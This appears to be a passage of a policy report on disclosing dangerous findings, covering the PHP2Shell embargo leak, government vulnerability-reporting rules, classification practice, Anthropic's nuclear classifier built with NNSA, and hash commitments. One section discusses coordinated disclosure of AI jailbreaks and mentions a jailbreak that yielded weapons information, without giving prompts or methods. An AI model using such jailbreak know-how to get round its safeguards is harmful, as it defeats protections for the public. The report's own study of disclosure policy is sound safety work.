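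Chainguard's decision to publish early was the most divisive. Barnes (2026) wrote in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, justified it by citing reports of attacks. Barnes thought those reports did not hold up. Even if Lorenc was right about them, Chainguard protected its own customers while putting others at risk, because attackers could study its version and work out what had been repaired while everyone else was still waiting for a fix.

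### Precautions and attacks

The notice gave almost no details of the flaws, but organizations could act on it because they knew whether they used PHP and when the patches would arrive. The European Union's computer emergency team advised those unable to patch immediately to consider disconnecting their public websites until they could. Hundreds of sites went offline. The British government took down 32 of its services, mostly as a precaution (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*). The Wikimedia Foundation switched off several systems, which left some readers unable to reach parts of Wikipedia, and the Finnish government and Edinburgh's city council also took websites down (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*).

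At least one attacker may have known about the flaws before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) cites an observation by Amazon from that day. Mass exploitation attempts began shortly after the patches came out.

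Accounts disagree about how much damage the attacks did. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that mass hacking had been largely averted. Five days later, the headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the attack as ravaging servers. The threat-tracking site OffSeq lists confirmed break-ins, including some on devices made by the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacks probably had some victims, but far fewer than the number of exposed servers would have allowed.

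It is unclear how much of that is due to the shutdowns. Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, compared the flaws to an unexploded bomb and said she had never seen such a dramatic response to an attack that had not yet happened (Slashdot, *Zoe Kleinman*, 2026). By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. A successful warning will always invite that question, because no one sees the attacks it prevents. But a day without a council website is a minor disruption when the alternative might be an attacker in control of the server. The authorities could also name an end date, which made the shutdowns easier to accept.

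In November the PHP team repaired seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Many servers will never be patched. Greig cites a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses running unsupported versions of PHP, and an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems may stay unpatched.

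By October, the PHP team, OpenAI, and several security companies and distributors knew the secret. Two of them, Calif and Chainguard, revealed it within a day of the first leak, one by accident and one on purpose. An AI developer planning an embargo, such as Larkmoor, should therefore draft its public notice before it briefs anyone, and agree with every recipient in advance on what will happen if the information leaks.

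### Reports to governments

In the PHP case the finders chose whom to tell. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report some flaws to the authorities in stages. The duty covers flaws that attackers are already using:

1. Within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, the manufacturer sends an early warning that the flaw exists.
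2. Within 72 hours, it sends general information about the product, the flaw and the attack, along with any steps that users can take. It also says how sensitive it considers the information.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it sends a final report with a fuller description, the severity and details of the update.

The manufacturer sends the reports through a shared platform to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users. The first two reporting stages resemble two-stage disclosure of AI evaluation results, in which a limited disclosure follows an initial signal. Short fixed deadlines make it hard for the manufacturer to wait until it is comfortable with the facts.

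In 2023, while the law was still a draft, several dozen security experts published an open letter opposing this duty. They warned that it would give many government agencies access to a running list of unfixed flaws. A spy or criminal who broke into the list could use every flaw on it, and some of the agencies might be tempted to use the flaws for surveillance. The United States already has a formal process for deciding whether to keep flaws secret for such purposes. The experts also feared that researchers would stop reporting flaws if vendors had to pass them to governments at once.

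Lawmakers partly accommodated them. The national team that receives a report may delay passing it to its counterparts for security reasons. In exceptional cases, ENISA at first learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, what the attack generally involves and that someone has raised a security concern. The law includes a second, smaller two-stage disclosure between public bodies.

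The best evidence on the experts' objection comes from China. Since September 2021, a Chinese rule has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them, even if no one is exploiting them. The rule also restricts publishing flaws before a patch is available and bars people from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

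Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* says that hackers based in China used more previously unknown flaws in the year after the rule took effect, and that the rule was a likely reason. The evidence for how the reports are shared is strong, but the evidence that the rule led to more such attacks is weaker, because the increase could have other causes and neither work follows a particular flaw from a company's report to a state attack.

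The rule also seems to have changed how companies behave. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, to the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because it had not told the government promptly. Microsoft has also changed its programme for warning security companies about flaws before patches come out. In August 2025, after a suspected leak from the programme, it stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members now get a written description when the patch is released.

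The European duty is narrower because it covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. A government that reads the reports still learns something, but it does not gain secrets that only defenders held. A legal duty to report every dangerous capability of an AI model would be closer to the Chinese rule, since it would include capabilities that no attacker had used. If a government wants such reports, it would help to separate the office that receives them from the intelligence services and to limit by law what the state may do with them.

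### A disclosure system for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose coordinated disclosure for AI jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A jailbreak resembles a software flaw in that an outsider often finds it and the model's developer can usually do something about it. Their proposal does not address the model's underlying capability.

They found that most developers offered no proper way to report a jailbreak. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had dedicated programmes, and both required researchers reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to be accepted and to sign a confidentiality agreement. These agreements can bar researchers from discussing a jailbreak even after the developer has fixed it, and may prevent them from telling another developer whose model has the same weakness. The companies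 also judge how serious each report is, mostly by unpublished standards. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that produced extremely dangerous weapons information, and received only an automatic reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a "two-tiered" solution, in which the tiers are stages of reform rather than stages of disclosure. In the first tier, which could start now, developers would run reporting programmes all year, publish their severity standards and share jailbreak data with one another. They would also rewrite their confidentiality agreements so that researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. The prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret. The new agreements would allow a form of two-stage disclosure, although the public signal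 would come after the repair instead of before it.

The second tier is an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who was submitting a report, grade the report by a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish and would release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's existing process.

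Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model shows that looser terms are possible. Anyone may submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, warn other developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with the company. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government had suspended access to the model, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that its openness is due more to outside pressure than to the level of risk.

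Their proposal assumes that developers can repair jailbreaks within an embargo of a few months. Google, however, has argued that such problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right about different jailbreaks, since blocking one family does not stop people from finding another. If an embargo were to end when the developer announced a fix, someone would therefore need to test the fix first. The incomplete PHP repair shows that fixes to ordinary software need testing too.

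### When nothing can be patched

A dangerous capability fits coordinated disclosure much less well than a jailbreak.

| | Software flaw | Jailbreak | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can repair it | The vendor | The model's developer, at least in part | Often nobody; the developer can restrict its own model |
| Who has to act | Users, by installing the patch | Developers of affected models | Health agencies, DNA suppliers, hospitals and others with no list of members |
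| Does a repair protect everyone | Everyone who installs it | Users of that model, for that method | No, because another company's model may have the same capability |
| When details become safe | Some time after most users have patched | After a tested fix on every affected model | Perhaps never |

A cyber capability is partly an exception. If a model finds a hundred flaws in hospital software, its developer can report each one to the vendor through the usual channels. But the model can still find more flaws, and no vendor can patch that ability. The developer can keep the model from the public, or offer it to defenders first, as Google did with Argon, but that only affects its own model. A developer that has already released its model for download can't take it back.

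Other developers are also more likely to rediscover a capability of the newest models than outsiders are to rediscover a software flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of about 200 unpublished software flaws and found that outsiders independently discovered around 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. AI may already have made that figure obsolete. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP fault on the same day, and Wiz reported it within two weeks. The three were probably looking in similar places with similar tools, so this one case can't establish a new rate. For a capability of the newest models, however, rediscovery is close to certain. Larkmoor expects two rivals to have the capability within six months.

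Project Zero's deadline is also a threat. If the vendor misses it, Project Zero publishes the details, and users at least learn that they need to protect themselves. Nobody could responsibly make the same threat about a weapons capability. Publishing Heron's prompts on day 90 would endanger the public because of Larkmoor's delay, and Larkmoor would know that no sensible evaluator would do it.

A deadline could still govern other things, such as how long a developer may keep the finding to itself. If Larkmoor tells the health ministry on the day it records the crossing, the ministry has about six months before the first rival model is likely to appear, but only about three if Larkmoor waits 90 days. Counting back from the expected arrival of other models makes more sense than copying the deadline used for software. The proposal "Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities" would give reports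 of such findings a government coordinator.

A second deadline could apply to the recipients. The ministry might have 30 days to say what it intends to do or to ask for specific details it lacks. A government that ignores a confidential warning doesn't face the public embarrassment that vendors face when they ignore a Project Zero report, unless someone eventually publishes the date the warning arrived. An independent custodian could release that date on a fixed day even if everything else stayed secret, because it reveals no hazardous details, and the threat of release would also work on the developer.

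Secrecy could also come up for review after six months, or as soon as a comparable model is public. Someone other than Larkmoor would then decide which parts of the file were still dangerous and release the rest. If the file opens unless the reviewer objects, a busy reviewer will eventually let something hazardous out, but keeping it closed until the reviewer acts can let an error survive for a long time, as the botulinum sequence shows. Staying closed seems the safer default for prompts and transcripts, while scores, human comparisons and harmless test tasks could reasonably be released by default on the review date.

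## How governments handle classified findings

Larkmoor would have to make its own rules about who may open its file, what a summary may contain and when the secrecy should end. Governments have used such rules for generations. The United States is a good main example because most of its secrecy rules are public.

### Levels, clearances and compartments

American officials classify information by how much damage its disclosure would do. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed and the Information Security Oversight Office oversees, sets three levels:

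- Confidential, if officials can reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security
- Secret, if they can expect serious damage
- Top Secret, if they can expect exceptionally grave damage

An official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe the damage its disclosure could cause, and should leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Officials may not use classification to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They must also set a date or event when the secrecy ends. The usual limit is ten years, or 25 for more sensitive material, with exceptions for the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

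The classification levels depend on how much harm disclosing a fact would cause, not on how dangerous the thing it describes is. Heron may be extremely dangerous, but disclosing how many hours Larkmoor spent testing it would not be, so an official following the order would leave that number unclassified.

A person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know to read classified information. Someone in the executive branch must confirm that the person needs the specific information for a government task, so a general with a Top Secret clearance can't read every Top Secret document. A few senior officials can also create special access programmes, which restrict exceptionally vulnerable information to a small number of people. These officials must review each programme every year.

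AI companies have copied parts of how governments handle classified findings. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes an Anthropic policy under which most staff would see a redacted summary of a capability report and a smaller group would see a nearly complete version. Pistillo and Stix propose that government AI safety institutes receive early findings from developers and, if necessary, classify them or mark them "controlled".

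### Above and below the tearline

Intelligence officers often need to warn local police about something without revealing the source. They can write a tearline report, which has the restricted text above a line and a releasable summary below it. The police receive only the summary.

*Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires agencies to issue most reports about threats with a tearline, a summary that must be consistent with the facts and judgements in the full report. If a report has no tearline, another agency can request one. The agency that wrote the report generally has seven days to respond, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent. It must give reasons for a refusal, and the requester can appeal. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012) linked the directive to the intelligence reform law that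 Congress passed in 2004. FAS still listed the directive in July 2026.

Agencies sometimes report a threat before evaluating it. If the report identifies specific targets, places or methods of attack, they must add an unclassified tearline that labels the source's credibility "undetermined" or "potentially credible". They must also tell recipients if they later change their view of the source.

Larkmoor could divide its own report in the same way:

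| Below the line, for the health ministry | Above the line, restricted |
|---|---|
| An unreleased AI model can probably replace specialists whom a biological weapons programme would need | The prompts and transcripts |
| Four of five outside biologists agreed; the fifth thought the test tasks were too easy | The biologists' full opinions, which discuss the transcripts |
| Other developers may have similar models within six months | The kinds of work the model did best |

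Some classified reports are divided by a tear line, with the full findings above it and a summary that can be shared more widely below it. If one of five biologists consulted on an evaluation doubts the result, the summary the ministry receives should include that doubt. Otherwise, it would make the result seem more certain than the full report does.

Tearlines, however, work better for intelligence agencies than for Larkmoor. An agency mainly wants to hide how it learned something, so it can often release the whole warning and still protect the source. Larkmoor has to hide part of what it learned, and the ministry may need that part.

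American terrorism alerts show that publishing a threat level alone can achieve little. From 2002 the government published a colour-coded level, and critics said it was telling people to worry without telling them what to do. The level never fell below yellow, the middle of the five. In 2011 officials replaced the system with alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend precautions and expire. A developer risks repeating the earlier mistake if its threshold signal comes without protective advice or an end date.

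### Neither confirm nor deny

Admitting that a record exists can itself reveal a secret. In the mid-1970s, the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. Americans still call this a Glomar response, and the 2009 order permits it when the existence of the records is itself classified.

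Refusing to confirm or deny that records exist protects a secret only if the agency also does so when it has no secret records. Suppose an agency receives 100 requests and has secret records on ten of the subjects. If it gives this reply to every request, the chance that each refusal involves a secret record is 10%. If it instead truthfully answers "no records" to 80 of the requests, only 20 refusals remain, and ten of them involve secret records, so the chance rises to 50%.

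Consistently refusing to answer a question can harm a government's interests. In 1985 New Zealand, which was banning nuclear weapons from its ports, turned away the American destroyer *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether the ship carried any. The ship may well have carried none, but if the United States had said so, refusing to answer about the next ship would have suggested that it did carry them.

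The practice also has to begin before there is anything to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

A developer that wants to issue warnings could answer questions about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but always refuse to say which pathogen, technique or target a finding concerns. Under this policy, Larkmoor could not deny a journalist's wrong guess, even if a denial would calm people down.

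### Secret from harmless pieces

Under the 2009 order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. This rule, called classification by compilation, addresses the same problem as in the earlier example, where ten yes-or-no answers pick out one capability in a thousand. A developer that approves each public statement separately could miss what the statements reveal together, so one person should keep a list of all the company's past public statements and check new ones against it.

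In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, recruited recent physics PhDs with no weapons experience and asked them to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. The experiment was, in effect, a dangerous capability evaluation of people instead of a model. The design was secret even though the books and articles the physicists used remained available in libraries.

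Information about nuclear weapons falls under a stricter rule. Officials can classify ordinary information under the 2009 order only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it. But the Atomic Energy Act covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons unless officials have released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without anyone deciding to classify it, no matter who thought of it.

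No higher court has settled whether the rule can bind private citizens. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and said he had used public sources and interviews. After about six months a newspaper printed similar material by another writer, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

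No one has settled how the rule applies to AI models either. If a model gave a tester an accurate new detail of bomb design, the answer might be classified as soon as it appeared on the screen. A company that did its own testing of a model's nuclear knowledge could therefore create classified information on ordinary computers, in front of staff who were not cleared to see it and might not recognize that it was classified.

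### What passed between Anthropic and the NNSA

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the work began in April with Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic says that the formal partnership began in February 2024 and that it runs no nuclear tests of its own.

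After about a year of testing, Anthropic and NNSA built a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as worrying or harmless. According to Anthropic, neither organization could share everything with the other, so NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds more. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then made corrections and repeated the process.

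| | NNSA to Anthropic | Anthropic to NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the models | High-level metrics and guidance | Access to Claude in a secure environment |
| Building the classifier | The shareable list of warning signs, example prompts and verdicts on the labels | Invented prompts and the classifier's scores |
| What each kept back | Detailed test results and the secrets behind the list | Users' conversations |

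Anthropic says it never received the detailed results of the tests on its own models. It learned enough to build a safeguard but not enough to check NNSA's judgement. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the company, in turn, used the invented prompts to protect its users' privacy.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying. FedScoop put the total at more than 300, so probably only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviewed flagged conversations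 together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic testers who did not know it was running.

Anthropic and NNSA disclosed that the tests had taken place and that a safeguard existed, but not whether Claude had crossed any nuclear threshold. This secrecy is defensible for nuclear weapons, and because Anthropic withholds all the results, readers can infer little from any one omission. But it leaves NNSA as the only body that can say how dangerous the models are, which it has not done.

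The government now plans something similar for hacking. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register in June, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer might therefore be told that its model crossed the threshold but not be shown the test. It then could not spot a mistake like the easy question format that hid o3's improvement in virology.

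### When the government wants to keep the flaw

A government that learns of a dangerous finding may want to use it. American agencies face this choice whenever they discover a flaw in widely used software. They can tell the vendor, or keep the flaw for spying and cyberattacks. They decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017:

1. The agency that found the flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA.
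2. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it.
3. If they disagree about what to do, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies decides. It weighs how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for intelligence.
4. If the decision is to disclose, an agency tells the vendor, normally within seven working days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

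Critics argue that the process leans towards secrecy. The NSA runs the secretariat and is also among the agencies with the most to lose from disclosure. Confidentiality agreements with sellers or foreign partners can keep a flaw out of the process. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. An unclassified summary for 2023 reported the disclosure of 39 flaws, ten of which agencies had submitted in earlier years. It did not report how many flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the critics are right.

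In the best-known case, the NSA reportedly used an attack tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. When the agency learned that someone had stolen the tool, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May criminals or spies used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. Earlier disclosure would have reduced the damage but not prevented all of it, because many of the victims had not installed the patch.

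Keeping a flaw secret is safest when nobody else is likely to find it. RAND's low estimate of how often flaws are rediscovered made secrecy look reasonable. It is much riskier now that two teams using AI can report the same PHP flaw on the same day. If Larkmoor's finding concerned hacking rather than biology, the company would do well to report the flaws to the vendors before it briefed an intelligence agency, or at the same time.

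### Too many secrets, and too few readers

Officials classify far more than they need to. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Carol Haave, a Pentagon security official, told Congress in 2004 that the figure might be half. Both figures are impressions, but an American appeals panel has also released further text from most of the documents it has reviewed. People appeal mainly when they expect to win, so we can't use the panel's decisions to estimate how much classified material overall should be public.

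Incentives explain much of the overclassification. An official who releases a real secret may lose a career or go to prison. The 2009 order also allows penalties for classifying too much, but officials seldom have reason to fear them. Classification then spreads, because anyone who summarizes a classified document must copy its markings. When Obama signed the order, agencies were using more than two thousand guides on what to classify, according to FAS, which hoped that a review required by the order would remove many obsolete rules. In November 2026 the Defense Department was still introducing tools to handle a growing volume of classified material, as Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported.

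Too much secrecy also keeps information from people who could act on it. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa, and that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not put them on its watchlist until late August 2001, less than three weeks before they helped hijack an airliner. The 9/11 Commission found that the NSA had information that could have helped identify Hazmi, but another agency had to ask for it, and none did.

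The commission's criticism applies to any second stage that releases information on request. A need-to-know rule depends on someone knowing in advance who will need the information, and people can't ask for something they have never heard of. The commission recommended that reports begin with their most shareable version, so that many people would see it and could ask for more. Larkmoor's first-stage signal would serve this purpose only if it reached laboratories and hospitals as well as the ministry.

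Sharing classified findings more widely increases the risk of leaks. By 2019 more than four million people in the United States were eligible for access to classified information. In 2023 investigators found that Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Air National Guard, had posted classified documents on Discord, a chat service. He had a security clearance, but nobody had effectively enforced the rule that he also had to need the information for his work. Supervisors had already noticed him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job.

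Classification can also silence the people best placed to correct a public mistake. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. Secrecy rules prevented him from explaining. His warning had little effect until 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

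Under the 2009 order, leaked information stays classified, so people who were briefed on it must still keep it secret. An AI researcher who accepts a government briefing could later see a false claim in a newspaper and be unable to say why it is wrong. The researcher may also find it awkward to publish an idea they had before the briefing, since an official could suspect that it came from the secret material. If a government briefs every leading expert on a model, there may be no independent expert left to discuss it.

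### The case for secrecy

Governments still have reasons to keep dangerous findings secret. A disclosure cannot be undone, so when the possible harm is very large and poorly understood, waiting keeps open the choice of whether to publish. Keeping some information secret also protects particular people. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a former official who said a careless declassifier might ruin cyber tools, put foreign relationships at risk and get people killed. Informants and foreign governments share more when they trust the recipient to keep quiet, and AI developers probably would too.

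Secrecy has also protected the public in the years before outside researchers made the same discovery. In the 1970s, IBM designed a cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. Its engineers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and strengthened their own against it. The NSA already knew of the method and asked them to keep it secret because it would have worked against many other ciphers. Banks and government offices used the stronger cipher without being told why it was designed that way. Outside researchers published the attack some 15 years later, around 1990.

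This is close to an ideal result for two-stage disclosure, since users got the protection at once without attackers learning the method. But it reduced trust, because outsiders couldn't find out why IBM had made certain design choices, and many suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. They were wrong about those choices but had good reason to worry about the key length, because the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break.

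The case for secrecy is strongest when officials can give defenders something useful without explaining it. NNSA's list of warning signs met that condition. The case is weaker for a general finding that a model can help make biological weapons, because officials may have no finished countermeasure to hand out.

### A finding that belongs to a company

Larkmoor's file would not fit easily into this system even if the company were American. The government doesn't own or control the file, so officials would need another legal power or the company's agreement to classify it. A government contract could change that, because contractors who produce something they think needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

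Governments do have other powers, and the US government used one on Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had ordered it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order.

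By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials described their evidence only verbally. The company worked out that the concern was probably a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials may have known more than they said. But the government had in effect given the company the first stage of disclosure without the second, so the people who knew the model best had to guess what was wrong with it.

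If Larkmoor gave its file to an intelligence agency, analysts might add secret information about groups seeking weapons. The combined assessment would be classified, and Larkmoor's uncleared staff could not read a conclusion about their own model. AI companies employ many foreign nationals, who generally cannot get American clearances. The company could ask the agency for a tearline written for its engineers, with the change they need to make and as much of the reason as possible.

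Most hospitals, DNA suppliers and public-health laboratories also lack clearances. In an emergency, the 2009 order allows an agency head to disclose classified information to people who would not normally qualify, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. This exception could work for informing a handful of DNA suppliers in a crisis, but it is poorly suited to preparing thousands of hospitals.

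A secret also loses value when others can discover the same thing. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. After that, secrecy protected little more than the fact that GCHQ had discovered them first, but Britain did not officially reveal its work until 1997.

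Larkmoor expects rivals to have a model like Heron within six months, and a foreign laboratory need not follow American secrecy rules. Classifying the findings for ten years would partly protect the prompts and transcripts, since other developers' models might respond differently. It would do little to hide the capability itself after the first few months, and defenders without clearances would be the last to learn of it. The order allows officials to end classification when a specified event occurs instead of on a set date. For the general finding, the public release of a comparable foreign model would be a sensible choice.

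DiMolfetta's report concerned an appointee whom President Trump had told to declassify whatever he liked, but the next official may prefer to classify everything. If Larkmoor wants to control its own warning, then before it hands anything over it should make a dated copy of what it already knows and get written agreement that its staff may go on discussing that material.

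## Proving a result without showing it

The dated copy that Larkmoor makes before briefing a government won't convince a sceptic on its own, because a company can put any date on its own file. Cryptographers have an easy way to commit publicly to a file's contents without revealing them. More elaborate methods, some invented for inspecting nuclear weapons, let outsiders check part of the result itself.

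### Sealing an answer

The hash functions that financial investigators use to code names can also turn a whole file into a short string of characters, called a hash. The hash changes if anyone alters the file, and with a good hash function, nobody can find two files that share one. Larkmoor could therefore make what cryptographers call a commitment by publishing the hash of its report on the day it records the crossing and releasing the report a year later. Anyone could then run the report through the same function and compare the result with the published hash.

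Very short answers need extra protection. Suppose Larkmoor commits only to whether Heron crossed the threshold. The file can contain only "yes" or "no", so a reader can hash both words and see which one matches. To prevent this, Larkmoor adds a long random number to the answer and hashes the two together. If the number has 128 binary digits, a computer trying a trillion possibilities a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Larkmoor reveals the number along with the answer so that others can check both.

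The company could still cheat by publishing one hash for "yes" and another for "no", then opening whichever suited it. To prevent this, it would have to number its commitments publicly and promise to open every one. It should also publish a hash after every evaluation, because otherwise the appearance of a hash would hint at the result. Even then, a commitment shows only that Larkmoor had written a particular report by a certain date, not that the report is true.

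### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic uses its models to search free software for security flaws, and publishes a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November 2026, it listed 7,349 of these hashes. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, the public sees only a hash and a date. Anthropic then adds severity ratings. When the repair deadline passes, it names the software and the type of flaw, and readers can usually download the original record and check it against the hash.

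Each record includes a description of the flaw, its location and the steps for reproducing it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. Anthropic doesn't list a random number among the contents, but the technical description probably makes the record hard enough to guess without one, since an outsider would have to match it word for word.

The dates are less dependable than the contents. They come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. To prove that a hash existed in June, an outsider would need a copy of the page saved in June. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the hash stays on the list, but readers never learn what the record contained. The reason is usually innocent, such as a duplicate or an edit that produced a new hash, but readers can't distinguish those cases from an embarrassing mistake.

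Hashes also cannot show that the flaws are real. When Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the company's claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on only 198 manual reviews. By November, outside security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, which answers much of the objection. However, the models had produced 37,966 candidates in all, and the programme prioritises the most serious, so the rate could differ among the rest. The confirmed findings also include flaws that others had already reported. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because it found that many reported findings were duplicates.

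### A red light or a green one

Arms inspectors have a harder problem because they must check an object they are not allowed to see. Past treaties between the United States and Russia focused on destroying missiles and bombers, not warheads. Under a treaty to destroy warheads, an inspector would have to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead without learning how it was built.

An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only whether the object passed. Britain and Norway designed one together and tested it in June 2009, in an exercise described in *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010). Norway played a country with nuclear weapons and Britain played the inspector. To avoid spreading knowledge about real weapons, they used radioactive cobalt in their mock warhead. The device measured the radiation from a sealed container and compared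 it with what the declared material should emit. It then showed a green light if there was enough of the material and a red one if not, and deleted the measurements.

By 2015, the device could check whether plutonium contained more than an agreed proportion of the type that weapons designers prefer, without displaying the actual proportion. The two governments tested this on real plutonium in Scotland. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), they still described the device as a research tool and said using it in real inspections would be challenging.

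The green light conveys about as much as a bare threshold signal. It is more believable because both sides design the machine and agree on the test. The inspector can also ask the host to replace some parts, and the inspector can then take the old ones away for checking. But the inspector still worries that the host has rigged the light, while the host worries that the machine secretly stores the measurements. Neither side can be sure that a modern chip contains nothing extra, because it has millions of parts that are too small for X-rays to show.

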